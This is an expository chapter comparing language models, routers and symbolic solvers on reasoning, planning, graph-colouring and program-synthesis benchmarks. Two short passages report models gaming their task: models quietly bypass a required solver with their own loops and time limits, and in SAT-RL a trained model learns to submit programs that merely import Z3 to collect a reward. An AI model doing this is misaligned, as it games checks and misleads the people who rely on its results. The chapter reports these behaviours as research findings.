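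## Routers trained to choose, and models that call solvers themselves

The systems described so far switch components after a failed attempt. A router instead predicts from the question alone which component should handle it, without waiting for a failure. Other systems leave the choice to the language model, which can call a solver as a tool at any point.

### What a router can save

In the earlier example, an attempt takes 3 seconds, the solver takes 60, and the model has a 40% chance of success per attempt on half of the problems and none on the other half. The best attempt budget gave an average of 43 seconds. A router that always recognised the problems the model can't solve could send them straight to the solver. The model would need 7.5 seconds on average for the rest, which would bring the overall average down to 34 seconds.

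If the router were right 90% of the time, and the solver still took over when the model failed, the average would be 38 seconds. At 80% it would be 42 seconds, hardly better than having no router. A router has to predict failures that a checker can observe, so it is most useful when questions are easy to tell apart and one component is clearly better for each type.

### A router on a Raspberry Pi

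A Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, can run only small language models. *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen, 2026) describes a router that sends most questions to other programs instead. Arithmetic goes to a calculator program, algebra to the SymPy library, and logic questions to an engine that applies if-then rules until no new facts appear. Only word problems go to the language model, Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

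A program first replaces each part of a question with one of 12 general classes, so "Calculate 4 + 3" becomes command, number, operator, number. Four finite automata, one per category, then read the sequence. A finite automaton is a simple machine that updates its state with each symbol it reads and accepts the sequence if it finishes in the right state. The L* algorithm built the automata partly from Phi-4-mini's yes-or-no answers about what belongs to each category, and revised them when they misclassified any of 40 labelled questions. Routing a question takes less than 0.05 milliseconds.

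The test used 100 other questions, 25 from each category:

| System | Arithmetic | Algebra | Logic | Word problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini alone | 48% | 40% | 53% | 8% | 37.3% |
| Phi-4-mini choosing among the same solvers | 95% | 76% | 59% | 5% | 58.7% |
| Phi-4-mini writing a Python program | 96% | 88% | 16% | 88% | 72.0% |
| Router, 30 tokens for word problems | 100% | 100% | 100% | 12% | 78.0% |
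| Router, 512 tokens for word problems | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 98.3% |

In the like-for-like comparison, the router scored 78.0% and the model choosing among the same solvers scored 58.7%. The 98.3% figure also reflects the longer answers to word problems. When Phi-4-mini had to choose, it often did not call the logic engine, and its logic score was barely higher than with no tools. In algebra, it produced malformed calls.

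The 30-token router was also 2.4 times faster than the tool-calling model and used less than half the energy. The 512-token version used 141 milliwatt-hours per question, nearly twice as much as the tool-calling model, because word problems still need long answers.

Sadhu and colleagues also tried automata that a simpler algorithm learned from the labelled examples alone. These automata misrouted 14 of the 100 questions, nine of them word problems, yet the score fell by only 3.7 points. At 30 tokens the model fails most word problems anyway, so misrouting them has little effect on the score. At 512 tokens, nine misrouted word problems could lower the score by about eight points, unless the wrong solver reported an error and the system passed the question back to the model.

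Perfect routing was probably easy on this test because each category came from datasets with their own style of question. The researchers' earlier hand-written rules also made no routing errors. Both the router and the logic engine could fail on a logic question in unfamiliar wording, since the engine reads only sentences in the style of its dataset.

A router can also choose by risk instead of type. *SafeGenChat*, by Aydin, Lakkaraju and colleagues, adapts the SOFAI design to a chatbot for questions about HIV. If a question's estimated risk is above a threshold, the controller passes it to a rule-based component, which gives a verified answer or declines, even if the language model has done well in the past.

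### Choosing among several solvers

*Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (Xu, Beckmann and colleagues, EACL 2026) uses a language model as the router. The model splits the input into separate questions, labels each with a type of reasoning, and assigns it to one of four solvers: Pyke for if-then rules, Prover9 for first-order logic, MiniZinc for constraint problems, or Z3. It then translates each question into the assigned solver's language.

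The researchers mixed questions from five sources, so the system had to work out what kind each one was. The table shows GPT-4o's results when it answers directly, when it answers directly with the router's label in the prompt, and when it uses the chosen solver.

| Questions | Direct | Direct, with label | Chosen solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based deduction (PrOntoQA) | 82.2% | 91.6% | 99.4% |
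| Rule-based deduction (ProofWriter) | 45.5% | 60.3% | 94.7% |
| First-order logic (FOLIO) | 63.7% | 76.0% | 69.1% |
| Ordering seven objects | 67.3% | 74.4% | 95.6% |
| Matching patients to clinical trials | 71.3% | 78.0% | 82.3% |
| All | 65.1% | 75.1% | 92.1% |

GPT-4o chose the expected solver for 98.0% of the questions, and the full system beat the best direct method by 17 points. On the first-order logic questions, however, GPT-4o did better answering directly with the label than through Prover9. The router chooses only among solvers, so it could not leave those questions to the model.

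Choosing the right solver is also not enough if the model cannot write in the solver's language. Qwen-2.5-7B routed 97.7% of the questions correctly, but the system built on it solved only 12.6%, while the same model reasoning step by step without a solver scored 60.8%. Adding the routing label to the step-by-step prompt lowered the model's score to 45.0%. After fine-tuning on translations written by GPT-4o, the system reached 50.1%, still below the model's score without a solver or label.

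In the 2025 preprint of the paper, Xu, Beckmann and colleagues measured the effect of bad routing by assigning solvers at random, and GPT-4o's score fell from 92.1% to 29.0%. If all four solvers were equally likely, a random choice would be right a quarter of the time, and those correct choices would account for about 23 of the 29 points. A wrong solver would then have produced a correct answer about 8% of the time. At that rate, a router would lose less than two points if it chose wrongly on 2% of questions, and about 17 points if it chose wrongly on 20%.

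Short questions were harder to classify. The system often mislabelled puzzles about the order of three objects but rarely those with five or seven, so its accuracy rose as the puzzles got harder. It also did worse when a prompt combined several questions. Given three at a time, it answered all three correctly in 54.4% of cases. This was better than every other method tested, but below the 78% expected if it answered each question independently with 92.1% accuracy.

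### Solvers as tools

A language model can also start the solver itself. Szeider (2025), in *MCP-Solver*, describes a program that offers solvers to a model through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to outside software. The model can add, replace or delete one item of a formal specification, view the numbered items, clear them, or run the solver with a time limit. For the five-vertex graph with three colours, it might build this specification in MiniZinc:

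```
1  int: k = 3;
2  array[1..5] of var 1..k: c;
3  constraint c[1] != c[2] /\ c[1] != c[3] /\ c[2] != c[3];
4  constraint c[3] != c[4] /\ c[4] != c[5];
5  solve satisfy;
```

The program checks every change before accepting it. If the model misspells a variable name, the specification stays as it was and the model receives an error message. The solver returns the status "sat" and a colour for each vertex. If the user then asks about two colours, the model replaces item 1, runs the solver again and gets "unsat". The checks catch errors of form, but they don't detect when the model has left out an edge.

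MCP-Solver supports MiniZinc, SAT solvers and Z3, but a person chooses one for each session. Szeider explains that instructions for all three would make the prompt longer and could confuse the model. The model decides whether to call the solver. In his test program, a second language model reviews the result, but by default an unfavourable review does not trigger another attempt. He demonstrates the system but reports no accuracy figures.

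*CP-Agent* (2025) gives the model a single, more general tool that runs any Python code the model writes. The model can therefore write its own search instead of using a solver.

*Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on 100 problems with 4,577 instances. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 63.4% of the instances by writing its own search code in Python, 70.2% by calling CP-SAT from Python, and 52.2% by calling CP-SAT through MiniZinc. Among the answers its programs returned, 92.4% were right with MiniZinc, compared with 89.3% with CP-SAT from Python and 81.2% with its own search. The other two models tested also did best overall with CP-SAT from Python and gave the most reliable answers with MiniZinc. A narrow interface seems to reduce wrong answers, but it also leaves more problems unsolved, probably because models know Python better.

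### How often models use the solver

Access to a solver does not mean that a model uses it. Pati and colleagues gave their twelve models a Python environment with SAT and SMT solvers and up to eight rounds of tool calls for each of the 329 combinatorial problems. They then sorted the code by what it used:

| Model | Code using a SAT or SMT solver | Brute-force loops | Gain in accuracy from tools |
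|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 47% | 14 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34% | 54% | 35 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30% | 60% | 52 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 26% | 21 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 48% | 39% | 9 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60% | 36% | 2 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1% | 48% | 23 points |

Most of these models wrote brute-force loops at least as often as they used a solver. That was not always a mistake, because loops are adequate for a small search and some of this code may only have checked an answer. More solver use did not always mean a larger gain from tools, since DeepSeek V4 Pro used solvers most and gained least. The counts do not include how often a model skipped the solver on problems it then got wrong, which would be a better measure.

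On an easier set of 266 problems, GPT-5.5 ran code only 111 times, so it answered at least 155 problems without running any. It still had the highest score with tools, 91.7%, compared with 87.6% without them. Skipping tools can therefore be sensible. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) treats unnecessary calls as the main fault of current agents, but its experiments also show that discouraging calls is risky. On hard tasks, which most models cannot solve without tools, accuracy fell a lot for each call avoided.

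A model can also bypass the solver inside a program that appears to use it. Wang, Song and colleagues found that models wrapped the call to CP-SAT in code that passed hard instances to an ordinary Python loop. The models also added their own time limits, and the researchers had to forbid both practices in the prompt.

When the prompt asked for efficient programs, about 13.5% of those using CP-SAT from Python contained limits that the model had not proved. For example, if a program allows only ten exam slots and the school needs eleven, the solver will report that no timetable exists. With this prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2's score using CP-SAT from Python fell from 43.9% to 36.5%. The two stronger models' scores changed by less than four points either way.

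### Training with solver feedback

Reinforcement learning can change how a model uses a solver. The model produces several responses to a question, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. Sun and Meel (2026), in *SAT-RL*, first trained small Qwen models on 1,260 worked examples with correct solver programs. They then used reinforcement learning on puzzles that ask whether a set of rules can all hold at once. During this stage the model could run code, read the output and try again. The score had four parts:

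| Condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| The answer has the required format | 0.1 |
| The answer is right, "I don't know", or wrong | 1, 0, or slightly below −1 |
| The last program runs and uses the assigned solver | 0.1 |
| Its formula is logically equivalent to the correct one | 1 |

A blind guess on a yes-or-no puzzle scores slightly below zero on average, so answering "I don't know" scores higher. Z3 compares formulas by looking for an assignment that satisfies one but not the other.

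After training, the nine-billion-parameter model scored 97.2% on new puzzles of the same kind, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 93.0%. It had scored 14.1% before training, mostly because its answers were in the wrong format. A fairer baseline is ReTool, a training method that rewards correct answers and working code but not solver use, which reached 83.5%. On a varied set of other puzzles, the solver-trained model scored 59.9%, the ReTool model 47.9% and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%.

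When the researchers removed the worked examples, accuracy fell to 54.9%, close to guessing. When they removed the reward for an equivalent formula, the model learned to submit programs that only imported Z3 and printed a message, which earned the small reward for running a solver. Accuracy was still 91.2%, but only 80.6% of the formulas were correct, so at least one answer in ten was right despite a wrong formula. When they stopped assigning a solver at random, over 99% of the calls went to Z3, and the score on the varied puzzles fell to 52.7%.

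The formula reward works only where the correct formula is already known, as it was here because a program had generated the puzzles from formulas. The rewards also favour using a solver on every puzzle. SAT-RL therefore trains models to use solvers and to translate puzzles into formulas more accurately, but not to judge when a solver is worth calling.

### Compared with an external controller

A controller that counts failures is the most predictable of the three, because the attempt budget limits the wait before the solver starts. A router with fixed rules is also predictable, but it can be wrong every time about a certain kind of question. A model with tools may take any number of rounds unless someone sets a limit, and that limit can greatly change the result. When Pati and colleagues rescored their recorded runs with a limit of four rounds instead of eight, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from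 70.5% to 33.7% and GPT-5.5 from 80.9% to 63.2%. The four-round figures are pessimistic, because the models were not told about any limit and might have finished in fewer rounds if they had been.

The cost comparison is less one-sided. On the Raspberry Pi, every choice of tool required a slow model call. For strong models, running code can replace long written reasoning. Tools cut GPT-5.5's average cost per problem from $0.28 to $0.15 and its time from 175 seconds to 91. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned much less than GPT-5.5 when neither had tools, and tools raised its average cost from $0.07 to $0.17.

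The external controller is clearly better at getting hard problems to the solver. If the check fails often enough, the solver runs, whether or not the model would have called it. With tools but no such controller, GPT-5.5 submitted invalid solutions to 44 of the 329 problems, which made up most of its 63 failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 submitted invalid solutions to 70. The models could have tested these solutions with a few lines of code, and an outside checker would have rejected every one.

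A designer can let the model keep its tools and use a separate program to decide whether to accept the answer. That program would test each proposed solution and accept "no solution" only if the solver had returned "unsat" for the final specification. Requiring only a solver call would be too weak, since the programs that did nothing but import Z3 would pass.

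## Does the combination beat its parts?

A combination can solve more problems than its language model alone and still be wasted effort, because the solver alone might have solved them all. It can also beat its own solver but lose to a better one. Many published tests leave out the comparison that would show this.

### What a fair test compares

A fair test compares the combination with three baselines on the same problems, using the same computing resources. The first is the fast model with the checker and the same number of tries, but without the solver. The second is the best solver available for the problem, which may not be the one in the combination. The third is a portfolio that runs the model and the solver separately and takes the first valid answer. A portfolio needs no feedback or handover and almost no controller, so a more elaborate design should outperform it to justify its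 added complexity.

Two parts are complementary if each solves problems that the other misses. Suppose out of 100 problems, both parts solve 50, only the solver solves another 20, only the model solves another 8, and neither solves the other 22. The solver alone solves 70, and a portfolio that gives each part its full time solves 78. The gain over the better part is always the smaller of the two "only" numbers, here 8. If the model solves nothing that the solver misses, a portfolio may save time but cannot solve more problems. To solve more than 78, one part has to help the other, for example when a suggestion from the model lets the solver finish a search it could not finish alone.

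A designer can count these problems before building anything, by running the model with a checker and the solver separately on a sample.

Comparing the methods at equal cost is harder. A solver usually runs on an ordinary processor, while a large language model needs expensive graphics processors, so ten minutes on one is not equivalent to ten minutes on the other. When the model is a paid service, money is probably the most practical common measure.

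Scoring can also favour one system unfairly. Solvable and unsolvable problems need separate scores, and an answer of "no solution" should count only if it comes with a proof or a complete search. Every system should get the same number of runs. Averaging time over only the solved problems makes a system that fails on the slow ones look faster than it is, so each failure should count as the full time limit.

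### SOFAI-v2 against its own parts

Khandelwal and colleagues report that SOFAI-v2 has a 10.5% higher success rate than a traditional solver and is up to 30% faster. Their main table covers random graphs in which each possible edge has an even chance of being present, with 200 seconds allowed per graph. These are the success rates for five of the seven graph sizes, as whole percentages:

| Vertices | Solvable: DSATUR | Solvable: SOFAI-v2 | Unsolvable: DSATUR | Unsolvable: Mistral-7B alone | Unsolvable: SOFAI-v2 | Even mix: SOFAI-v2 |
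|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 80 | 80 | 77 | 38 | 94 | 84 |
| 20 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 46 | 76 | 39 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 54 | 73 | 39 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 54 | 28 |

Over all seven sizes, SOFAI-v2 averaged 59% on the even mix and DSATUR averaged 40%, so the 10.5% figure is not a simple average of these results and must come from some other selection.

On solvable graphs, the combination did barely better than DSATUR alone. SOFAI-v2 and DSATUR had identical scores at six of the seven sizes, and the difference at 20 vertices, 7.3% against 5%, is about two graphs. Mistral-7B alone did not colour any solvable graph with ten or more vertices, so it could add little to DSATUR's results.

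Nearly all of the gain came from unsolvable graphs. At 20 vertices, SOFAI-v2 scored 76% on them and DSATUR scored 4%. The model gets credit on these graphs for answering "NOT SOLVABLE" without proof, while DSATUR gets credit only after ruling out every colouring. A program that always answered "NOT SOLVABLE" would score 50% on the even mix of solvable and unsolvable graphs, and SOFAI-v2 scored less than that from 20 vertices up.

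Counting a graph as solved if any of three runs succeeded raised the scores further. If a model replied "NOT SOLVABLE" at random 18% of the time, the reply would appear in at least one of three runs 46% of the time, which matches Mistral-7B's score on the unsolvable 20-vertex graphs. With five rounds in each run, the chance would be 95%. DSATUR would gain nothing from repeated runs because it makes the same search every time.

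The 30% saving in time was measured on 50-vertex graphs with no time limit. SOFAI-v2 averaged about 14,000 seconds on both the unsolvable graphs and the even mix, while DSATUR averaged about 20,000. A run that ends with the model answering "NOT SOLVABLE" skips DSATUR, so the user gets no proof that the graph is unsolvable. If about 30% of runs ended this way, they would account for the whole saving.

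The reported 10% time saving on solvable 50-vertex graphs is hard to explain. SOFAI-v2 coloured none of these graphs under the 200-second limit, although the model's five attempts take only about 20 seconds. Without the limit, each run should therefore have taken about 20 seconds longer than DSATUR alone. The paper gives the fastest of three runs for the systems with a model, which may account for some of the difference. The average may also include runs that ended early with a wrong "NOT SOLVABLE".

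Results for the older SOFAI-v1 have the same problem. It gives the model one attempt without feedback, then calls the same DSATUR solver. On solvable 15-vertex graphs, the model alone found no colourings. SOFAI-v1 solved the same 80% as DSATUR alone, but averaged 33 seconds compared with DSATUR's 54. A model that never succeeds cannot make the solver faster, so something other than the design must explain the difference.

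### How fast current exact solvers colour graphs

The solver in this comparison was also unusually slow. *Advancing Branch-and-Price for Graph Coloring* (Zheng, Baldacci and colleagues, 2026) tested eight exact colouring programs on 500 random graphs, using a desktop computer and a limit of one hour per graph. One of them, a 2012 version of DSATUR, found the smallest number of colours for all 100 graphs with 70 vertices, and proved that fewer would not work, in 1.82 seconds on average. This is a harder task than the one in SOFAI-v2's test, where the number of colours is fixed in advance. The 100 runs took about 182 seconds in total, so each must have finished within SOFAI-v2's 200-second limit.

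The difference is even greater on sparse graphs. The 2012 program averaged at most 0.01 seconds on graphs of 70 to 110 vertices in which each edge had a 10% chance of being present. Khandelwal and colleagues' DSATUR averaged 112 seconds on unsolvable graphs with the same edge probability and at most 50 vertices, and it solved only 51% of them. The most likely cause is a slow implementation, perhaps one without the shortcut for interchangeable colours.

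Khandelwal and colleagues chose DSATUR partly because it is easy to adapt to a fixed number of colours. But a SAT solver can directly determine whether a fixed number of colours is enough. The program in Brand, Faber and colleagues (2025), *A Customized SAT-based Solver for Graph Coloring*, finds the smallest number by using a SAT solver to test k colours, then k + 1, and so on until a colouring exists. For a 50-vertex graph with nine colours, the simplest formula has 450 variables and about 5,600 clauses, which is small for such a solver.

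The number of graphs each program solved, out of 100 at each size, shows where random graphs become difficult:

| Program | 70 vertices | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSATUR (2012 version) | 100 | 100 | 79 | 60 | 48 |
| Simple SAT formula | 99 | 89 | 82 | 64 | 46 |
| BPCOL+ (Zheng and colleagues' program) | 100 | 100 | 97 | 93 | 71 |

On 70-vertex graphs, the 2012 program took less time on average than a single attempt by Mistral-7B, so the best number of Mistral-7B attempts on every graph in SOFAI-v2's test is probably zero. A fair test of the design would need graphs of about 100 vertices or more and a much stronger model than Mistral-7B.

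The best available solver can itself be a combination of solvers. DSATUR solved more of the graphs with up to 25% of the possible edges, and BPCOL+ solved more of the denser ones. A rule that picks between them by edge density would have solved 478 of the 500 graphs, compared with 461 for BPCOL+ alone. This rule was chosen after the results were known, but a program can measure a graph's density before choosing a solver, and the rule doesn't need a language model.

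The ranking also depends on the kind of graph. In Brand and colleagues' tests, DSATUR solved 71 of the 137 graphs in the DIMACS collection, a standard benchmark that includes many structured graphs, while the SAT-based programs solved 91 to 93. DSATUR beat all of them on random graphs. Brand and colleagues suspect that the clauses a SAT solver learns are less useful when a graph has little structure. A combination tested only against DSATUR could therefore look good on DIMACS just because DSATUR is a weak baseline there.

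### o1 and Fast Downward in 2024

Such comparisons have a longer record in planning, where the results have changed quickly. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, against the planner Fast Downward on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. Fast Downward solved every problem in the table below.

| Problems | Solved by o1-preview | Average time, o1-preview | Average time, Fast Downward |
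|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 97.8% | 40.4 s | 0.12 s |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 52.8% | 83.4 s | 0.12 s |
| Blocksworld with random names | 37.3% | 111.1 s | 0.12 s |
| Logistics | 94.0% | 84.1 s | 0.13 s |
| Logistics with random names | 52.0% | 167.4 s | 0.13 s |

The best earlier model had solved 62.6% of the Blocksworld problems, so o1-preview was a large advance. But it took over 300 times as long as the planner and cost about 42 cents per problem, while the planner ran on a personal computer at almost no cost. Combining them could not have improved on the planner here, because the planner solved every problem. On 110 harder problems with 6 to 20 blocks, o1-preview solved only 24%.

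Valmeekam and colleagues also made 100 Blocksworld problems unsolvable by adding an impossible goal. The model identified 27 of them as unsolvable, gave a full but necessarily wrong plan for 54, and returned an empty plan without explanation for the other 19. With random names, it identified 16% of the unsolvable problems but also labelled 11.5% of the solvable ones unsolvable. Neither the model's plans nor its claims that a problem is unsolvable are safe to accept without a solver.

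Adding a sound checker with feedback helped a great deal, though it raised the cost. The loop ran for at most ten rounds, and for fewer when the results levelled off or the bill grew too large:

| Task | o1-preview alone | With checker | Cost alone | Cost with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 6 to 20 blocks (110 problems) | 24% | 98% | $52 | $139 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle (55) | 13% | 44% | $43 | $203 |
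| Colouring 20-vertex graphs (50) | 64% | 94% | $27 | $56 |
| Travel planning (180) | 10% | 65% | $68 | $432 |
| Trips through ten cities (200) | 4% | 16% | $131 | $535 |

These results suggest that the loop beats the model alone, but they don't separate the effect of feedback from that of extra tries. They also don't make the loop a good choice where a solver exists. On Blocksworld, the loop with the checker cost $1.27 per problem and still missed two. Travel and trip planning are different because those tasks are given as text, which someone would have to formalise before an exact solver could work on them.

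The cheapest model was sometimes the best to put in the loop. On calendar scheduling, GPT-4o-mini solved 97% of the problems for $2.48 in a loop of up to 50 rounds, while the smaller reasoning model o1-mini solved 94% for $2.70 without a checker. Comparing models at equal cost can therefore reverse their single-try ranking.

### Planning with newer models

By 2026, the strongest models solved about as many planning problems as the best planners. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared them on 360 new tasks from eight domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some tasks were very large, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each model had one attempt without tools, and the plan validator VAL checked its plan. Each planner had 30 minutes on one processor core.

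Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the researchers added in a later revision, solved 245 tasks. Scorpion Maidu, which had won one of the competition's tracks, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, DeepSeek-R1 157 and GPT-3.5 none. When the researchers replaced every name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 and GPT-5 solved 152. Two years earlier, misleading names alone had ruined a model's planning.

The totals for Gemini and Scorpion Maidu are close, but their strengths are not in the same places. Each domain had 45 tasks:

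| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Scorpion Maidu | Best of three planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34 | 29 | 29 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 44 | 23 | 31 |
| Floortile | 25 | 21 | 21 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 36 | 45 | 45 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 16 | 31 | 34 |
| Sokoban | 15 | 22 | 22 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 45 | 30 | 38 |
| Transport | 30 | 33 | 33 |
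| Total | 245 | 234 | 253 |

A portfolio of Gemini and Scorpion Maidu would solve at least 279 tasks, 34 more than Gemini alone. That total is the sum of the higher score in each domain, and it would be larger if the two succeeded on different tasks within a domain. This makes planning one of the clearest cases in which the parts complement each other.

The baseline matters here too, as the last column shows. The other two planners were LAMA, a common baseline, and DecStar, the winner of another track. Running all three for 30 minutes each would solve at least 253 tasks, more than Gemini solved. Adding Gemini raises that minimum to 282. The actual gain could be smaller or larger than 29 tasks, since the published totals do not show which solved tasks overlap.

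According to Corrêa and colleagues, the models still use orders of magnitude more time and energy than the planners, which typically solve a task within seconds on a single core. It therefore makes sense to run the planners first and give the model the tasks they fail to solve, though a controller could send Childsnack and Spanner tasks to Gemini early. The test also accepted any valid plan, and classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the task requires the shortest one.

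A model that uses a planner as a tool can still be slower than the planner. In *SokoBench* (2026), reasoning models wrote the problem file for Sokoban puzzles and a planner solved it, with up to three failed attempts allowed. This was considerably slower than having the same models reason alone. A fair comparison has to include the time spent writing and repairing the file as well as the planner's running time.

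The model and the solver may also complement each other because they differ in their ability to tell what cannot happen. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 planning questions. Some asked about single steps, such as which actions are possible now. Others asked about reachability, such as which facts can never become true, or about landmarks, the facts that every successful plan must make true at some point.

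A statistical model with two separate abilities fitted the answers better than one with a single planning ability. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the answers about single steps but hardly changed those about reachability and landmarks. In seven of eight models, a scratchpad for recording visited states and dead ends did no better overall than ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

To report that no plan exists, a solver must establish whether the goal is reachable. If the pattern holds for larger models, scaling up the fast model will improve its proposed plans more than its "no solution" answers, and the solver will remain more valuable for those answers. This is uncertain because the strongest current models are far larger than those in the study.

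### Program synthesis in 2026

Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026), in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, compared language models with symbolic tools on four ways of generating programs from formal specifications:

- **Reactive synthesis:** build a controller that responds to its inputs and always obeys rules written in temporal logic, such as "every request eventually gets an answer".
- **Syntax-guided synthesis:** write a function that meets a specification and uses only the operations in a given grammar.
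- **Protocol completion:** fill in the missing expressions in a protocol for cooperating computers, written in the specification language TLA+.
- **Recursive functions:** complete a partly written function on lists or trees so that it has the stated properties.

The symbolic tools had ten minutes per problem on ordinary processors. Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, had ten minutes on a high-end graphics processor and received the same prompt repeatedly until an answer passed the checker. GPT-5 had one try, with at most 16,384 tokens of output and a total of ten minutes for writing and checking. On recursive functions, all time limits were 15 minutes. Neither model received feedback.

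The table gives the number of problems solved. The last two columns count problems that only the symbolic tool solved and problems that only a language model solved.

| Task | Problems | Symbolic tool | GPT-5 | Qwen | Only the tool | Only a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive synthesis | 433 | 396 (ltlsynt) | 229 | 50 | 143 | 5 |
| Syntax-guided synthesis | 148 | 137 (cvc5) | 143 | 96 | 4 | 10 |
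| Protocol completion | 171 | 140 (PolySemist) | 136 | 102 | 16 | 17 |
| Recursive functions | 42 | 41 (Cataclyst) | 41 | 39 | 1 | 1 |

The tools alone solved 714 of the 794 problems, and adding the language models raised the total to 747. Of the 33 extra problems, 17 were in protocol completion, where PolySemist and the models together solved 157 problems, 12% more than PolySemist alone. GPT-5 alone solved 11 of those 17, Qwen alone solved one, and both models solved the other five.

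A portfolio would hardly be worth building for reactive synthesis. ltlsynt solved 396 problems, and the models solved only five that it did not. ltlsynt also took an average of 4.6 seconds on the problems it solved, compared with 107 for GPT-5. GPT-5's score depended on the output language. It solved 229 problems when it described the controller in the input language of a model checker, but only 150 when it wrote in a low-level circuit format called AIGER, where 145 of its answers contained syntax errors.

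GPT-5 beat cvc5 on syntax-guided synthesis. In Li and colleagues' earlier experiment, cvc5 had comfortably beaten GPT-3.5, though on other problems, so the lead had passed from the solver to the model within about two years. The new problems come from the public files that cvc5's developers use to test it. This may favour cvc5, but GPT-5 may have seen the files in training. cvc5 ran with its default settings and might solve more with others.

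On recursive functions, the two best systems each missed a different problem. GPT-5 and Qwen both solved the one problem that Cataclyst missed, but both failed on another that Cataclyst solved. Qwen was the fastest, averaging 9 seconds on the problems it solved, compared with 39 for Cataclyst and 48 for GPT-5, and it usually needed only one try. The checker here only searches for counterexamples, so a pass is strong evidence but not a proof.

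To make the comparison fair, Egolf and colleagues would have liked to equalise the product of time and computing power, but nobody can measure it across such different hardware, and OpenAI does not disclose what GPT-5 runs on. Equal time limits gave Qwen far more computing power than the tools. GPT-5 had an even larger advantage, which the researchers tried to offset by allowing it only one try.

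That choice means the GPT-5 figures do not measure the model-plus-checker baseline. More tries or a larger token budget might raise them, since GPT-5 ran out of tokens on 72 of the 433 reactive problems. The selection of problems also favours the models. The reactive problems come from a competition collection of 1,586 entries, and the researchers kept only those marked as having a solution, to avoid confusing the models. A tool that can also prove that no controller exists gets no credit for it in this test.

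The grammar also affected the results. PolySemist uses it to organise its search, while for a language model it is an extra constraint. When the researchers dropped the grammar for the models only, GPT-5 solved 149 protocol problems and Qwen 133. GPT-5 solved more than PolySemist's 140, but on an easier task. Which figure is relevant depends on whether the user needs an answer that follows the grammar.

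### When a combination wins

The combination can beat its parts only if they fail on different problems. Gemini and Scorpion Maidu do so in planning, as do GPT-5 and PolySemist on protocols. Mistral-7B and DSATUR did not on solvable graphs, nor did o1-preview and Fast Downward on small Blocksworld problems. Average scores don't show whether failures overlap, since two systems with equal scores may solve the same problems or very different ones.

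Combining a language model with a solver can save time only if the solver is slow on some problems. cvc5's 137 successes took about 250 seconds in total, so at most four took more than a minute. A controller could run cvc5 for one minute, hand the remaining problems, at most 15, to GPT-5, and resume cvc5 if GPT-5 failed. GPT-5 averaged 29 seconds on the problems it solved, while cvc5 spent ten minutes on each problem it failed to solve. Plan-SOFAI likewise gained most where Fast Downward ran out of time, although it accepted plans that reached only some of the goals.

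The combination also needs a checker that can check the model's answers in time. In the reactive synthesis test, GPT-5 wrote 41 controllers that the model checker could neither verify nor refute within the time limit, and a new ten-minute run did not settle any of them. Some may have been correct, but a sound system could not have returned them. The same checker timed out on 42 of ltlsynt's controllers, but Egolf and colleagues counted those as solved because ltlsynt constructs its answers to be correct. When checking is slow, a solver that guarantees correct answers has an advantage that a faster or stronger model does not remove.

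A combination can beat a portfolio, which runs the parts independently, only if the parts exchange information. The best example is geometry. GPT-4 could not write a single valid proof, so running it alongside AlphaGeometry's engine would have added nothing, but a trained model that suggested new points for the diagram raised the number of problems the engine solved from 14 to 25. The suggestions need not come from a language model, since HAGeo generates them with hand-written rules.

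When a problem is stated in words, the model is necessary, and the comparison is between having it reason in words and having it translate the problem for the solver. In He and Wang's tests, translation helped GPT-4o on Zebra puzzles, where the search is large and the rules are explicit, but hurt it on science questions that relied on unstated facts.
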